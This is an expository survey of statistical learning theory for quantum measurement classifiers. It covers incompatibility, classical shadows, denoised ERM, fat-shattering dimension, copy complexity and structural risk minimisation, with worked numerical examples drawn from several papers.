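Counting groups of compatible classifiers can greatly overstate how much incompatibility hinders risk estimation. For example, infinitely many classifiers measure the spin of a single qubit along some axis and report the outcome, and no two are compatible unless their axes are the same or opposite. Yet three averages determine all their expected risks.

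Count each label and each outcome as +1 or −1. Let w_x be the average of label times outcome when the learner measures along x, and define w_y and w_z in the same way for the other two perpendicular directions. A classifier whose axis has components n_x, n_y and n_z then has expected risk

1/2 − (n_x w_x + n_y w_y + n_z w_z)/2

In the earlier example, where the labels named the plus and minus states, w_x is 1 and the other two averages are 0. The formula gives the x classifier a risk of 0 and the z classifier a risk of 1/2. It gives a classifier with an axis halfway between x and z a risk of 0.146, although the learner never measured along that axis.

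In *New Bounds on Quantum Sample Complexity of Measurement Classes*, Heidari and Szpankowski use classical shadows to apply this idea to larger systems. The learner applies a random rotation to each particle, measures it in a fixed way, and records the rotation and the outcome. An ordinary computer uses this record to calculate a matrix, called the shadow, whose average over the random choices is the particle's state. The learner can copy the shadows freely and use them to estimate the loss of any classifier.

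For a qubit measured along x, y or z at random, the estimated loss of the x classifier is −1 if the learner measured along x and the outcome matched the label, and 2 if it measured along x and the outcome did not match. After a measurement along y or z, the estimate is 1/2. No real particle can have a loss of −1, but the estimate is correct on average. In the example, the estimate for the x classifier is −1 a third of the time and 1/2 otherwise, which averages to zero.

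These estimates are noisier than those for compatible classifiers. They range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires nine times as many examples. For 100 axes and an accuracy of 0.1, that is about 3,730 examples, compared with 41,500 for separate batches. With fewer than nine axes, separate batches need fewer examples.

For a general class, Heidari and Szpankowski prove that the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best classifier is at most of order

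(V/ε²) ln(|C*|/δ)

V measures how noisy the estimated losses can be. C* is the set of extreme points of the class, which are the classifiers that are not random mixtures of others. A mixture's risk is the average of the risks of its parts, so at least one part has a risk no higher than the mixture's, and the learner only has to search the extreme points. The theorem requires a bounded loss and finitely many extreme points. The set of all axes has infinitely many, so the learner would first have to replace it with a finite list of closely spaced axes.

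The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers even if no two are compatible, but V can be very large:

| Classifier on q qubits | Upper limit on V |
|---|---|
| Tests for one particular state | 3 |
| Depends on only k of the qubits | 4ᵏ |
| Says "yes" to half of the dimensions | 0.75 × 2^q |

The dimension of a system is the largest number of perfectly distinguishable states it has, which is 2^q for q qubits. For a classifier that divides the dimensions evenly, the limit is 768 with ten qubits and almost 800,000 with 20. The shadow method therefore suits classifiers that depend on a few qubits or test for a few particular states. *Learning k-qubit Quantum Operators via Pauli Decomposition* (2021) had already studied classes of uncountably many measurements. Its bound for classifiers that depend on k qubits grows as k·4ᵏ times the logarithm of the total number of qubits.

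The proof also holds only when ε is small enough, because a few extreme estimates can distort an average. The original shadow method avoids this by splitting the estimates into batches and taking the median of their averages.

### Identical copies and different examples

Classical shadows and shadow tomography, a related method that Scott Aaronson introduced, were designed for many copies of one unknown state. Training examples are usually in different states, but if they are independent draws from one distribution, their measurement statistics match those of identical copies of the average labelled state. The expected risk of every classifier depends only on that average, so methods for identical copies can estimate the risk. These methods do not give the loss on each individual training state.

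Shadow tomography measures all the copies jointly, in a way designed to disturb them little. The number of copies it needs grows only with powers of the logarithms of the number of measurements and of the dimension, even for incompatible measurements with a large V. In principle, this avoids most of the extra copies that incompatibility would otherwise require, but in practice it requires a joint operation on thousands of stored particles, whereas classical shadows require only one measurement on each.

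### Infinite classes and lucky outcomes

Plain ERM can fail on an infinite quantum class even when all its classifiers are compatible. Suppose one classifier has a risk of 0.1, and each of the others ignores the particle and tosses a coin with its own bias between 0.49 and 0.51. Because there are infinitely many coin-tossers, some will match every label by luck, however many examples there are. ERM picks one of these over the good classifier because the good classifier makes errors on about a tenth of the examples.

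In *Fat Shattering, Joint Measurability, and PAC Learnability of POVM Hypothesis Classes*, Magner and Padakandla (2023) prove that this problem is common. In a finite-dimensional system, ERM fails to learn any infinite class of compatible classifiers that contains its own limits, unless the classifiers cluster only around ones that always give the same answer.

Denoised ERM avoids this problem by leaving out the coin tosses. The learner makes one joint measurement on each particle and records the outcome. For each classifier, it then calculates the probability of an error given that outcome, instead of generating a random answer. Every coin-tossing classifier now has an estimated risk between 0.49 and 0.51, and the learner selects the good classifier.

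Denoised ERM needs a capacity measure for probabilities, since a quantum classifier may output "yes" with any probability between 0 and 1. A set of states is shattered at scale γ if each state can be given a threshold such that, for every way of labelling the states "high" or "low", some classifier's probability of "yes" is at least γ above the threshold at each high state and at least γ below it at each low state. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest such set. Magner and Padakandla prove that a class is distribution-free learnable exactly when this dimension is finite at every scale, which is the quantum counterpart of the fundamental theorem for VC dimension.

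Every class on a finite-dimensional system is learnable, because a finite number N of measurements can approximate all the others. The learner can test each of the N on its own batch of examples. For spin classifiers with axes in the x–z plane and ε = 0.1, 63 axes are enough. With δ = 0.05, the theorem then requires about 395,000 examples for a single qubit. Scoring the same 63 axes on one set of shadows would take about 25,000, though part of the saving comes from better constants. In large systems N can grow exponentially with the dimension, so a learnable class may still need too many examples to be practical.

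### What joint measurements can gain

Batches and classical shadows both measure the particles one at a time. Guţă and Kotłowski (2010), in *Quantum learning*, study the problem of telling two unknown qubit states apart and allow any measurement on the whole training set. The risk of the best strategy exceeds the lowest possible risk by an amount that falls as 1/n.

The formula for spin classifiers suggests why. When the two labels are equally common, an axis that is off by a small angle θ has an excess risk proportional to θ². With n particles, the learner can typically find the axis to within an angle of order 1/√n, so the excess risk is of order 1/n.

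Guţă and Kotłowski prove that directly learning the best measurement for telling the two states apart is typically better, by a constant factor, than estimating both states and calculating the measurement from the estimates. The measurement that is best for estimating the states is incompatible with the one that is best for learning to classify them. The result supports Vapnik's advice, which they quote, not to solve a more general problem on the way to the one of interest.

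The advantage of a joint measurement can grow with the dimension of the system. Das and Magner (2026) construct a problem that shows this in *Advantage of Entangled Learning Rules in Quantum Measurement Class Learning*. Particles with one label are in a completely random state. Particles with the other label are slightly more likely to be found in one half of the dimensions, and the learner has to work out how the dimensions divide. They state that, for accuracies finer than about 1/d in dimension d, measuring one particle at a time takes at least order d⁵ examples, while a joint measurement takes at most order d⁴.

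The printed proof does not establish these exponents. It uses a known lower bound of order d³/γ², where γ is the relative difference between the two halves, but substitutes the much smaller accuracy ε for γ. With γ held constant, the lower bound is of order d³. With order d² examples, a joint measurement can pick out the right division from the list used in the construction. The construction therefore still gives a factor-of-d advantage, which is 1,024 for ten qubits. The lower bound applies to learners that do not adapt later measurements to earlier outcomes.

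Das and Magner also bound how much joint measurement can help. If a small number of approximately compatible groups cover the class, a learner that measures particles one at a time needs at most polynomially more examples than the best joint learner. In their example, the class has a fixed number e of extreme points, and the number of groups is at most about (C/ε)ᵉ for some constant C. This is polynomial in 1/ε, but with ten extreme points and ε = 0.1 it is C¹⁰ × 10¹⁰, so the guarantee can be very weak.

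### More copies of each example

If the learner knows how to prepare the training states again, it can measure several copies of each. *Statistical Complexity of Quantum Learning* defines the copy complexity as the number of copies needed for a given accuracy. The paper separates two errors that arise when the learner has N examples and S copies of each. The generalisation error comes from seeing only N examples and would remain even if the learner knew their states exactly. The knowledge gap comes from measuring only S copies of each example.

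Banchi, Pereira and Pirandola (2021), in *Generalization in Quantum Machine Learning*, bound the first of these errors for two equally common labels. They treat the loss on each training state as known. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the measurement that ERM chooses is above the lowest possible for these states by at most

2√(B/N) + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

B measures how much the state depends on the input. It is 1 if every input produces the same state, and it can't exceed the dimension. For ten qubits, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound therefore lies between 0.04 and 0.66. A small B doesn't guarantee accurate classification, because a learner that receives the same state for every input generalises almost perfectly but can only guess. This is the usual trade-off between estimation error and approximation error.

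The knowledge gap depends on how the learner uses the training copies. If it estimates the average state for each label and calculates the best measurement from them, the gap is of order d/√(NS). If it instead processes the training copies together with each test state, the gap is of order (NS)^(−1/3), apart from logarithms. The second rate is slower but does not depend on the dimension. Ignoring constants, estimating the states gives a smaller gap only when the total number of copies exceeds d⁶, which is 64 for one qubit and about 10¹⁸ for ten. The second method also uses up new training copies for every test case.

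Both forms of the knowledge gap depend on the product NS, while the generalisation error depends only on N. With 10,000 particles, using 10,000 different examples gives the same knowledge gap as using 100 examples with 100 copies each, but a tenth of the generalisation error. Repeated copies are worthwhile when new labelled examples are much harder to obtain than new copies of old ones.

Using several copies of the test state helps too. If a classifier is wrong with probability 0.3 on each copy of a given state, a majority vote over 11 copies is wrong with probability 0.08. But the bound on the generalisation error rises by a factor of about √11, or 3.3.

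Extra copies also make it possible to assess a classifier on its own training examples. *Measurement-Budget Allocation in Quantum Learning with Finite-Shot Generalization Guarantees* (2026) proposes training first, then measuring new copies of each training state with the chosen classifier and reporting the resulting error. Its guarantee requires that the measurement outcomes used to compute this error were not used to choose the classifier. The guarantee still includes a capacity term, of order √(d/N), because the new copies are of the same examples used in training.

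Sometimes the learner can recover ordinary data from single copies. *Analysis of the sample complexity for PAC-learning functions defined over quantum states* (2026) considers possible states that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. A suitable measurement then either identifies the state without error or gives an inconclusive result. The probability of an inconclusive result can be the same for every state, so discarding these results does not change the distribution. SRM can then run on the identified examples as usual.

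The number of examples the learner needs depends on how much the states overlap. For the states "up" and "plus", the measurement succeeds about 29% of the time, so the learner needs roughly 3.4 times as many examples as with ordinary data. The learner must also know the possible states, and the method can handle at most two possible states for a single qubit. The learned rule assigns labels to identified states, so applying it to a new particle requires another measurement that may fail.

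### Bounding overfitting by information

Caro and colleagues bound the difference between a quantum learner's average risk and its average error on a separate test system, which accompanies the training system. If the two systems are entangled, measuring one can affect what the learner should expect from the other, and their bound has terms for this. These terms vanish when the test and training particles are prepared separately and the learner outputs an ordinary description of a classifier. For independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, the average difference is then at most

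√( I / 2N )

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the training examples and the chosen classifier. A learner that chooses from 1,000 classifiers can have an I of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9. With 10,000 examples, the average difference is at most 0.019.

This bound does not depend on whether the 1,000 classifiers are compatible. It limits overfitting, but incompatibility mainly makes a good classifier harder to find, which the bound does not measure. It also holds only on average over training sets, so it gives no confidence level for a particular one.

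### Quantum classifiers for ordinary data

Much of quantum machine learning uses ordinary inputs, such as images, which a circuit turns into quantum states. Because the learner can rerun the circuit, SRM applies as usual, except that each output is noisy because it is estimated from a limited number of runs.

A common classifier of this kind estimates the average outcome of a measurement and outputs "yes" if it is above a threshold. The average outcome is a linear function of the 4^q − 1 numbers that describe the state of q qubits, so the classifier is linear and the VC dimension of the class is at most 4^q. For ten qubits this limit is over a million, which is far too large to give a useful bound with 10,000 images.

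Limiting the allowed measurements gives smaller classes. Gyurik, van Vreumingen and Dunjko proved that capacity depends closely on the number of dimensions on which these measurements act and on their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of their matrices. Raising a limit on either quantity step by step gives a structure for SRM, much as raising a limit on the weights does for a neural network. The number of adjustable gates in the circuit gives another structure. *Statistical Complexity of Quantum Learning* quotes a bound of order √(G ln G / N) for circuits with G such gates.

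Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Problem-Dependent Power of Quantum Neural Networks on Multi-Class Classification*, argue that the risk of quantum classifiers follows a U-shaped curve as the circuit grows, without the second descent seen in large neural networks. The risk rises on the right side of the curve mainly because the training error rises. In deep circuits that behave almost like random ones, the outputs hardly vary with the input, and training makes little progress. This is an unusual cause, so the curve may support SRM less than it seems to.

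If a deep circuit can reproduce every shallow one but ends up with a higher training error, training has failed to find its minimum. A complexity penalty does not address this problem, because SRM assumes that ERM succeeds in each class. Du and colleagues instead train circuits of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and choose the size at the curve's lowest point.

### A structure for quantum data

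To run SRM on unknown quantum states, the user needs a nested sequence of measurement classes and a penalty that allows for incompatibility. For finite classes, separate batches and the union bound are enough to build both. Suppose the smallest class has ten compatible classifiers, the next has 100 in ten groups, and the largest has 1,000 in 100 groups. There are 10,000 particles, and the total failure probability is 0.05. Each class gets a third of the failure probability, and a third of the particles for the groups that first appear in it. Hoeffding's inequality then gives these penalties:

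| Classifiers | Compatible groups | Penalty, ordinary data | Penalty, quantum data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.396 |

SRM's usual guarantee holds with the larger penalties. However, the user has to divide the particles among the classes in advance, so including a large class makes the estimates for the small ones less accurate. With ordinary data, the only effect of adding a class is to slightly reduce the other classes' shares of the failure probability.

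The order in which the learner tries the classes also matters. If a classifier in the smallest class has a training error of 0.02, its guaranteed risk is 0.053, and neither of the other classes can give a lower one. The learner can then stop and use the remaining 6,667 particles as a test set, with a margin of 0.017.

Classical shadows avoid dividing the particles. If class k contains classifiers that depend on at most k qubits, one set of random single-qubit measurements can score every class, and the penalty roughly doubles with each extra qubit. With a million examples, seven classes and 1,000 new classifiers in each, the constants in Heidari and Szpankowski's proof give a penalty of 0.014 for one qubit, 0.057 for three and 0.91 for seven. Their theorem covers one class, but a union bound over the seven extends it to the whole structure. The result is very close to ordinary SRM, except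 that the penalty includes V to account for the noise of the shadows.

For infinite classes, the nearest thing to a suitable penalty comes from Magner and Padakandla's bound for denoised ERM. If g approximately compatible groups cover a class whose fat-shattering dimension is at most D, the bound corresponds to a penalty of order

√( g(D + ln(1/δ)) / n )

This bound includes both capacity and incompatibility, but the factor g may be much too large. The lower bound on the number of examples depends only on the fat-shattering dimension. The spin classifiers also show how misleading a count of groups can be, since covering all the axes more accurately takes more and more groups, while three averages are enough to score every classifier.

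SRM on ordinary data can also be universally consistent. The quantum version of this property holds for a system of fixed finite dimension, because the class of all measurements is itself learnable. The infinite-dimensional case is harder, since the classes must keep growing with the sample. A 2022 paper by Padakandla and Magner has "universal consistency" in its title, but its bounds for individual classes rely on plain ERM. Magner and Padakandla later showed that these bounds are often infinite, even for learnable classes. A consistency result based on them would therefore cover only sequences of classes for which the bounds are finite.
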